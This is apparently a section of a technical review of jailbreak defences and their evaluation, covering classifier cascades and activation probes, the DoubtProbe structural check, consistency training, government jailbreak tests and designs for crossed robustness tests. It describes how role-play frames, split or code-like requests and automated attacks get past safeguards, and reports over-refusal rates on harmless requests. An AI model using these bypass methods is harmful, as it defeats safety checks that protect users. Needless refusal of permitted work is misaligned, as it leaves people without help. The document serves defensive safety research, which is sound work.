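None of the paid testers found an attack on the cascade that answered all eight questions in enough detail. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean record comes from the same kind of bounty testing, with an estimated 1,736 hours of work and about a third as many queries as the cascade received. So the system is hard for bounty hunters to break, but experts with automated tools might still succeed.

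### The cascade and the activation probe

Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, and nearly all exchanges are harmless. A cascade runs a smaller classifier first and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. The first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average compute per exchange was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second classifier would use alone.

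An attack can get past a cascade by fooling only one stage. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 93% overall. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

The final system replaces the first classifier with an activation probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal states. The model computes these states anyway as it reads and writes. At token t, the probe joins the states from all layers into one long list ψₜ and calculates

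p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b),

where W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Training the probe was more complicated, because each label covers a whole exchange and the probe has to judge it before it is finished. Suppose two conversations begin with the same question about frying pans, and only one goes on to a pancake recipe. The shared opening then appears once with a "harmful" label and once with a "harmless" one, and if every token counts equally in training, the probe learns to give it a 50% score. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving token t a weight proportional to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the probe's raw score averaged over the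 last 16 tokens. A token with a score of 2 then gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −4. Scoring the opening as harmless therefore adds almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation adds a large one. The averaging prevents a single odd token from triggering a refusal.

The probe missed only about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work hadn't been used in training. It performed nearly as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining them worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the test leaves out the longest contexts, such as the 64,000-token texts that Fu and colleagues used.

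The probe's success is consistent with the roleplay experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues, in which the harm signal largely survived on the tokens of the request itself. A probe that runs on every token can detect the signal there, even if the model is about to comply.

In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then decides using a combined score that weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would end in a refusal.

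Anthropic describes this refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new design accounts for a drop of about a third. The single exchange classifier refused less than the final system. The clearer gain is in computation, which fell by a factor of about 40 from the exchange classifier. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biology teacher could see far more refusals than the average of one in 2,000.

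### Checking structure and meaning

Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples of harmful content. DoubtProbe, published in June 2026, also checks for signs that a prompt's structure is being used to hide something. It has two branches and blocks a prompt if either one flags it.

The structural branch makes three calls to a language model. The first breaks the prompt Q into a structured summary S. The second writes a new prompt Q̂ from S alone. The third compares Q, S and Q̂ and flags any important omission. For example, if a user hides a request for pancakes in a series of list operations, the summary may record only that the user wants to process a list. The new prompt then leaves out the pancakes, and this omission counts as evidence of concealment. The other branch asks a language model directly whether the original prompt is harmful.

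Yin and colleagues prove that if two different requests have the same summary, no reconstruction from that summary can preserve what distinguishes them. This is true of harmless requests too. The method works only if jailbreaks lose noticeably more in the summary than ordinary prompts do, which is a question for experiments. These are the attack success rates on Qwen2.5-72B, with each branch alone and with both:

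| Attack | No defence | Structure only | Meaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play scripts | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| PAIR prompts | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Requests hidden in code-like structures | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |

The structural branch works as intended on code-like prompts. Against the most effective of the five code-like formats, the full system reduced the attack success rate from 96.9% to 0.2%. But the structural branch had almost no effect on role-play scripts, probably because a story stays intact when it is summarised and rewritten. The structural branch is therefore useful for detecting requests split into pieces, but the system needs its other branch to detect requests hidden in a frame such as role-play.

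The full system blocks whatever either branch blocks, so in the first row it should stop at most the sum of what the two branches stop separately, 0.5 + 10.2 = 10.7 percentage points, but it stopped 17.9. Either the verdicts or the model's answers varied between runs, or the versions differed in some other way, so gaps of several points in this table may not be meaningful.

False refusals were low, at 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of suspicious-looking harmless requests. With Llama-3.1-70B running the checks, the rates were 6.8% and 2.3%. Neither set includes harmless requests with the same code-like structures as the attacks, although the structural branch would be most likely to block those requests by mistake. A programmer's long, innocent prompt may also lose a lot of detail when it is summarised.

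DoubtProbe added only about 5% to the waiting time in a small test with five harmless and five harmful prompts. Its checks run while the main model writes its answer, which the system holds back until it has a verdict. But the checks require four extra calls to a large model for every request, and the 5% doesn't include that extra computation.

Most of the prompts in these tests came from existing collections and had not been adapted to DoubtProbe. When Yin and colleagues ran three automated searches directly against the defended system, the searches succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 requests. The 10% was for PAIR, whose ready-made prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time. None of the fixed prompts in the four optimised sets had succeeded, a result that clearly understated what a search can achieve.

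### Training a model to ignore the frame

Unlike filters, consistency training changes the model itself, teaching it to respond to a framed request as it would to the plain one. In the simplest version, the developer records the model's refusals of plain harmful requests and trains it to give the same refusals to the jailbroken versions. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that this method teaches the model to memorise surface features of the examples.

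In their alternative, published in May 2026, the model learns from its own current replies. They start with two identical copies of a model. The student receives the jailbroken prompt and writes a reply. The teacher, whose weights never change, receives the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's reply. For token t of the reply, the training signal is

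δₜ = log P_student(token | jailbroken prompt) − log P_teacher(token | plain request),

with both probabilities also depending on the reply so far. Say the student starts its answer to the café story with "Sure", which it had a 60% chance of doing. The teacher, faced with a bare request for a pancake recipe, would have done so 1% of the time. Then δ = log 60 ≈ 4.1, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student starts with "Sorry" at 5% and the teacher would have done so at 90%, δ is about −2.9 and training makes it more likely. Because the student writes new replies throughout training, the teacher corrects the mistakes the student is making at that point.

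Han and colleagues trained three small models on 100 harmful requests and their role-play versions. They then trained a separate attacking model against each resulting model and gave it up to 40 tries at each of 83 new requests. The paper gives several different figures for the simpler method, and these come from its detailed results. GPQA Diamond tests science, MATH-500 tests mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

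| Model and extra training | Attack success | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, recorded refusals | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, own replies | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, recorded refusals | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, own replies | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
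| gpt-oss-20b, none | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, recorded refusals | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, own replies | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The drop in attack success is very large, and it holds against an attacker that adapted to each model. With 83 requests, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The zero for gpt-oss-20b with recorded refusals means little because that model had largely stopped giving useful answers to anyone. It scored 3.5% on a science test where guessing would get about 25%.

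The new method also degraded capabilities more than the phrase "minimal capability degradation" suggests. Qwen3-8B lost 19 percentage points in science and 22 in mathematics, and all three models became worse at following exact instructions. Training the three models took about 16 hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the simpler method.

The capability tests contain no harmless role play, so they can't show whether the models learned to refuse the role-play frame as well as the harmful request inside it. This is a risk because the training used only harmful pairs. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model trained only on harmful examples refused more than half of the harmless composite prompts.

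The attacks also all used role play and scenarios, both in the training prompts and in the examples that the attacking model started from. A developer could pair a plain request with a fragmented or reordered version in the same way, since the teacher only needs a version that the model already refuses. Han and colleagues didn't try this, so their results support training against frames but don't show whether the method works against other arrangements.

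### Tests by a government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has examined several developers' safeguards. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that safeguards were improving but could still be bypassed in some way on every system the institute had tested. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

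How long it takes to break a model may be more informative than whether it can be broken. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk about the institute's work, Davies reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. He attributes the improvement to engineering effort, because capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models (R² = 0.097). This agrees with the large differences between developers in the tests on fragmented requests.

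In May 2026, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. Six hours is far less than the times reported for Anthropic's classifiers, but this is weak evidence about which company's safeguards are better, because the institute's testers are specialists, the bounty hunters estimated their own hours, and the two tests covered different kinds of harm.

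OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't confirm how well the final version worked because the deployed system had a configuration problem. Cunningham and colleagues found in their own testing that bugs in the software around the filter could act as effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system as users will receive it. OpenAI's later results for GPT-6 Astra leave out the production safeguards, so they can't confirm how well the final version worked either.

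## Testing structural robustness separately from lexical robustness

Many tests of defences change a request's wording and arrangement together. If a defence stops a role-play prompt, for instance, the result doesn't show whether the model can now handle new wording, new arrangements or only similar role-play prompts. To find out, a tester has to change wording and arrangement separately and then together.

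### A crossed test

The tester writes each core request in several wordings and puts every wording into every arrangement, which statisticians call a fully crossed design. With four wordings and four arrangements, each request has 16 versions, so 50 requests make 800 prompts. The tester also puts harmless requests, such as requests for waffle recipes, into the same arrangements to measure false refusals.

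The smallest crossed test has two wordings and two arrangements. These invented results show how often a pancake assistant breaks its rule:

| | Original arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2% | 22% |
| New wording | 4% | 35% |

The new wording alone adds 2 percentage points and the new arrangement alone adds 20. If the effects added up, both changes together would give 2 + 2 + 20 = 24%. The measured rate is 35%, so the interaction is 11 points.

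A wording-only test would cover only the left-hand column. The developer would see violations rise from 2% to 4% and might conclude that the assistant is nearly immune to jailbreaks. More paraphrases, misspellings and translations would not correct this mistake, because they all keep the original arrangement.

The 11-point interaction represents real extra violations, but it doesn't establish that the two changes reinforce each other inside the model. The new wording multiplies the odds of a violation (the chance of a violation divided by the chance of none) by about 2, and the new arrangement multiplies them by about 14. Multiplying the baseline odds by both gives a predicted rate of 36.5%, slightly more than the measured 35%.

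Interactions also take many attempts to measure. With 100 independent attempts in each cell, the 95% interval for this one would run from about −2 to 24 points, and with 400, from about 4 to 18. The 20-point effect of the arrangement would be clear even with 100.

Kwon ran a crossed test of content and vocabulary, using a design fixed in advance. Prompts were harmful or harmless, and either contained alarming words or did not, with 120 prompts in each of the four cells. Harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 170 and alarming words by about 9, so refusals depended much more on content. But the cells contained different requests from three public collections, so differences in topic could explain part of both effects. A test that puts every request in every cell avoids this problem. The first word-matching program also missed inflected forms and put some prompts in the wrong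 cell, but Kwon corrected this error before scoring.

### Harmless requests in the same arrangements

Training against jailbreaks can make a model refuse harmless requests written in the same style, as in *WildTeaming at Scale*. A test for this should use harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, as in the pairs that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote by hand and placed in identical frames.

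False refusal rates vary widely between models. Among five models that *RefusalBench* (2026) selected for a closer test, the rate on legitimate biology prompts ranged from 0.4% for Amazon Nova Pro to 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The tester should therefore first measure each model's rate in the original arrangement.

The choice of harmless requests also matters. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts to six models and found that they rarely refused those from older collections of harmless requests. Jordan then looked for borderline prompts, which a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. *RefusalBench* likewise left out two subjects expected to show almost no variation. Selecting prompts this way makes an effect easier to detect, but the resulting rates describe borderline requests and would exaggerate the effect on ordinary ones.

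### Controls

Testers should measure a frame's effect by comparing the frame with neutral text of the same length. The roleplay experiments lacked this control.

Comparing two frames of equal length can show whether an effect depends on wording, but it can't rule out an effect of length. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested openings that claim legal authority, such as that of a lawyer, and found that they made small models refuse more often. The researchers then reworded the openings, keeping the same length and style. Out of 200 requests, Llama refused 11 with one version of the lawyer opening and 12 with the other. Apertus, another small model, refused 34 with the original and 57 with the rewrite. Both versions raised refusals above the level with no opening, so the effect did not depend on one choice of words.

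*Compositional Jailbreaking* checked that each transformation survived in the final prompt, but the tester also has to confirm that the rearranged prompt still makes the same request. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each prompt to the model twice. In one pass, the model has to identify the request, including its action, object and goal. In the other, it answers as an assistant. If it can't identify a request for a pancake recipe in the first pass, its failure to provide one is little evidence of safety. If it identifies the request but gives the recipe anyway, a failure to understand doesn't explain why it complied. However, a model told to look for the intent may recognise more than it does in ordinary use.

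Each arrangement needs to be tested with several wordings, because any one wording may be unusually weak or strong. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) makes this point about refusal tests on GPT-4-series models, where a model that looks robust on one prompt can change its answer after a small rephrasing.

To find out whether training generalises, the developer should keep whole families of arrangements out of the training data. If the training includes café stories, a test with a story about a hotel kitchen is too similar to show this. The developer could exclude all stories from training and then test with stories, and do the same with split requests in a separate run.

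Testing a model on new requests isn't enough to separate structural from lexical robustness. Xu and colleagues trained two older models on HarmBench, and the average success rate of 13 attacks fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench requests and by 26.1 points on new ones. The improvement seems to carry over to new requests, but the same 13 attacks produced both sets of prompts, so the test doesn't show how the models would handle a new prompt arrangement. The 26.1-point average also needs checking, since all 13 figures for Qwen on the new requests are identical to those for Mistral on HarmBench, which is probably a copying error.

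Finally, the tester should report both the mean success rate over arrangements and the success rate under the worst arrangement for each request. Suppose three arrangements each get recipes for a different third of the pancake questions. Each arrangement has a success rate of 33%, and so the mean is also 33%, but an attacker who can try all three gets a recipe for every question. As with the six orders of the brunch prompt, the tester should choose the worst arrangement from one set of attempts and measure it on another.

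### What zero violations can establish

Suppose the assistant gives no recipe in 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of a violation, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^100.

If the true violation rate is 3%, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 100 attempts. By the usual 95% standard, a tester who sees none in 100 attempts can therefore only rule out rates above about 3%. For n attempts with no violations, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so bringing it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a violation.

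The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent, and variants of one request usually aren't. An assistant that recognises a question about crêpes may refuse it in every wording, while another question gets through in most of them. If each request has m variants and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the effective number of independent attempts is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

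For 10 requests with 10 variants each and ρ = 0.5, the 100 attempts count as about 18 independent attempts, and the limit rises from 3% to about 15%. If all variants of a request always have the same outcome, they count as only 10, and the limit is 26%.

Xu and colleagues' test of attack stability suggests that such clustering is common. They used each of 13 attacks to write ten prompts for each of 12 questions. In 88 of the 156 attack-question pairs (56%), all ten prompts had the same outcome. If the attempts were independent and each had a 20% chance of success, this would happen in only about 11% of pairs. Some of the uniform results may come from attacks that almost never worked on the tested model, but repeated attempts with those attacks also add little information.

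Refusals of the same prompt are also fairly consistent. Jordan excluded clearly harmful requests and retried about 4,500 refusals four times each, and only 399 counted as variable. Some of the others may not have counted because the two judge models disagreed.

A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually add new requests before adding more variants of old ones. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can repeatedly draw random samples of whole requests, each with all its variants, and see how much the results change. Drawing individual attempts instead would treat related outcomes as independent and understate the uncertainty.

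### One attack under different system prompts

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) kept each jailbreak prompt fixed and changed only the system prompt. They used three automated attacks, PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA (which relies on the target model's token probabilities), to write jailbreak prompts for 50 AdvBench requests. They prepared every prompt against a model in its default configuration, then sent it unchanged to the same model with five other system prompts.

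Each of the five describes a personality trait, such as openness or agreeableness, and was not designed to affect safety. The seven models were open-weight ones with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Park and colleagues turned off the usual randomness in the replies and had GPT-4 rate them from 1 to 10, counting only a 10 as a success. Plain requests never succeeded in any configuration. These are some of the results for the jailbreak prompts:

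| Model and attack | Default | Lowest with a personality | Highest with a personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LAA | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13B, LAA | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 2% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 16% | 12% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, AutoDAN | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Park and colleagues emphasise that at least one of the five personalities had a higher success rate than the default in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, but chance alone would produce about as many. If all six configurations were equally safe, one of the personalities would have the highest rate five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations, ignoring ties. In half of the 18, the highest rate exceeded the default by only one or two requests out of 50. Across all 105 comparisons with the default, the personality's success rate was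 higher in 52, lower in 33 and the same in 20.

The largest changes are too big to dismiss in this way. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality raised LAA's successes from 1 request to 29. It left AutoDAN's success rate on the same model unchanged, so the personality doesn't help every attack. LAA's increase also did not recur on two other collections of requests, where its success rate on Llama-2-7B was 0% in all six configurations. Those tests used a keyword search to judge the answers, but this is unlikely to explain the zeros, because the search had wrongly counted 53.2% of unsuccessful answers as jailbreaks in a validation test. On Llama-2-13B, LAA's success rate did vary across configurations, from 7% to 50% on one collection and from 2% to 14% on the other.

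Ordinary role descriptions also had large effects. Park and colleagues tested 15 that users had shared online, using LAA on the two Llama 2 models. On the larger model, which had a default success rate of 14%, the rate ranged from 4% with a performance engineer to 64% with a philosophy tutor. On the smaller model, all 15 roles raised the rate, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. Adding any system prompt might explain part of the increase on the smaller model, but it can't explain the wide spread among the roles.

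To check the effect of wording, the researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each personality, of nearly the same length, and tested them on Llama-2-13B with LAA. The trait explained 73.5% of the variation in success rates, so paraphrases of one trait gave broadly similar results. But all five original descriptions had lower success rates than the average of their paraphrases, by 6 to 17 points. The original description of agreeableness lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases averaged 18.4%. Someone who tested only the original wording would have concluded that agreeableness makes the model safer, but on average it made the model slightly less safe.

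Park and colleagues propose a stability score, calculated as 1 − 2 × the standard deviation of the success rates. The score can mislead when reported without those rates. Llama-3-8B got a perfect score against AutoDAN because the attack never succeeded, but a model would also get a perfect score if the attack always succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B got a low score against LAA because several personalities made it safer than its default. Reporting the mean and the worst configuration avoids both problems.

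The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the attack success rates measured on them are a poor guide to current products. The study is mainly useful as a warning about test design. An operator's system prompt is one of the segments in the final input, so a developer who tests a model without one has tested only one arrangement. The crossed test should therefore include several realistic system prompts.

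### Judges and the order of steps

A rearranged prompt can also lead to a rearranged answer. If the assistant says to flip the pancake before pouring the batter, each step may appear in a real recipe, but the answer is useless. A judge that ignores order would count it as a success.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (September 2026) tested this directly in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They started with 137 WikiHow how-to procedures that a moderation filter had flagged, and used a language model to identify which steps depended on earlier ones. They then made three versions of each procedure, one in the original order, one in a different valid order, and one in an order that broke at least one dependency. Only the order of the steps differed, not their wording, so a good judge should accept the valid reordering and reject the invalid one.

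One study compared its own judge, SEAV, with five existing judges. SEAV lists the steps of an answer, checks each against web sources, works out which steps depend on others, and scores whether someone could follow the procedure. JADES breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each.

| Judge | Originals accepted, of 137 | Verdicts changed by valid reordering | Verdicts changed by invalid reordering |
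|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64 | 26.6% | 71.9% |
| Language model with web search | 60 | 13.3% | 81.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 136 | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| JADES | 76 | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 77 | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| SEAV | 136 | 9.6% | 61.0% |

The percentages cover only procedures that each judge accepted in the original order. StrongREJECT almost never changed its verdict, so it was consistent but nearly insensitive to order. The language model without web search detected many invalid orders, but it also changed its verdict on about a quarter of the valid ones. In a crossed test, a judge like this could produce an apparent effect of arrangement even if all the answers were equally useful.

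Wu and colleagues conclude that only SEAV combines low instability with substantial sensitivity to order. The language model with web search was nearly as stable, with 8 changed verdicts out of 60 compared with SEAV's 13 out of 136, and it was more sensitive to order. Its main weakness was that it rejected more than half of the original procedures. SEAV also had an advantage because it infers dependencies in much the same way as the method that produced the test. Some of the dependencies inferred for the test may be wrong, and a judge would be right to accept an order that breaks those.

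SEAV also rejected 26 of 51 multi-step JailbreakBench answers that three people had unanimously labelled as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues call these cases disagreements because nobody independently checked which verdict was right. People labelling answers for harmful compliance may not be judging whether the instructions work. Testers can report both measures, because a wrong answer to a harmful request is still a failure to refuse.

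SEAV judges one answer at a time, so it can't detect a recipe spread over several replies. It also costs about $200 per 1,000 answers, so researchers running a large crossed test might need to use it on only a sample of the answers.

A judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied the structure and framing of judge prompts and tested several wordings of each combination. The harmful rate was 13.6% when the prompt asked for one overall verdict and 10.7% when it split the judgement into parts. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could shift the rate by more than 20 points. A tester should therefore use the same judge prompt, word for word, in every cell and publish it. Even then, the judge may make different errors in different arrangements, which Chouldechova and colleagues warn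 would invalidate the comparison, so human reviewers should check a sample of verdicts from each cell.

### What common benchmarks leave out

Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys. Most of them measured attacks by success rate alone (20 according to the paper's text, 18 according to its table), and none measured stability. Their own framework, Security Cube, evaluates attacks, defences and judges separately:

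| Part of the test | What Security Cube measures |
|---|---|
| Attack | Success rate, stability, transfer to other models, effect on internal states, cost in tokens and time |
| Defence | Relative reduction in attack success, effect on ordinary tasks, added cost |
| Judge | Difference from human results, agreement between judges, cost |

These measures would reveal some weaknesses that a single success rate doesn't. But the stability measure has the same limitation as the score from Park and colleagues, since an attack that always fails on a question is as stable as one that always works.

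Security Cube doesn't separate the effects of wording and arrangement, because it compares complete attacks, most of which change both. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Best-of-N, which changes only characters, succeeded on 4.5% of requests. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside another task, succeeded on 79.5%. On a second set of requests, the figures were 10% and 36%. These gaps suggest that the model resisted new spellings much better than new arrangements, but ReNeLLM's rewriting may account for part of the difference. A crossed test would try the rewriting and the nesting separately.

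The framework's concentration index would be easy to adapt to arrangements. It squares each model's share of an attack's total success and adds up the results. With arrangements in place of models, a value near 1 would mean that nearly all violations came from one arrangement. The six invented orders of the brunch prompt give 0.52, compared with 0.17 for an even spread.

### When a new arrangement needs new words

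One objection to the crossed test is that nobody can change arrangement without changing wording, since framing and splitting both add words. If so, the two columns of the table also differ in wording, and either difference could have caused the 20-point effect.

A controlled comparison needs to hold only one of structure and wording nearly fixed. Moving complete segments changes their order without changing any words. A frame can leave the core request unchanged word for word, and the tester can compare the frame with neutral text of equal length. Rewriting the frame in several ways then shows whether its effect depends on particular words. The legal openings increased refusals in both wordings, and the personality traits in Park and colleagues' study explained most of the variation among its paraphrases.

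The reply works only if results vary more between arrangements than between wordings of the same arrangement. That condition was not met in the test of judge prompts, where wording had more effect than structure or framing. The paper therefore describes its results as a measure of sensitivity to prompt variants, without claiming to have separated the causes cleanly. A tester has to measure the variation within arrangements as well as between them, and statistical methods can help separate these sources of variation. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) used logistic regression and a sensitivity analysis to estimate how much personas, paraphrases and other factors contributed to false refusals.

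The objection is strongest for split requests. Moving a segment can have almost no side effects, as long as phrases such as "the question above" still refer to the right thing. But splitting a request into three questions about batter, pan and timing requires rewording it, so a comparison with the plain request measures the effects of splitting and rewording together. A tester can isolate part of the splitting effect by sending the same three questions in one message and then in three separate messages, which keeps the wording constant.
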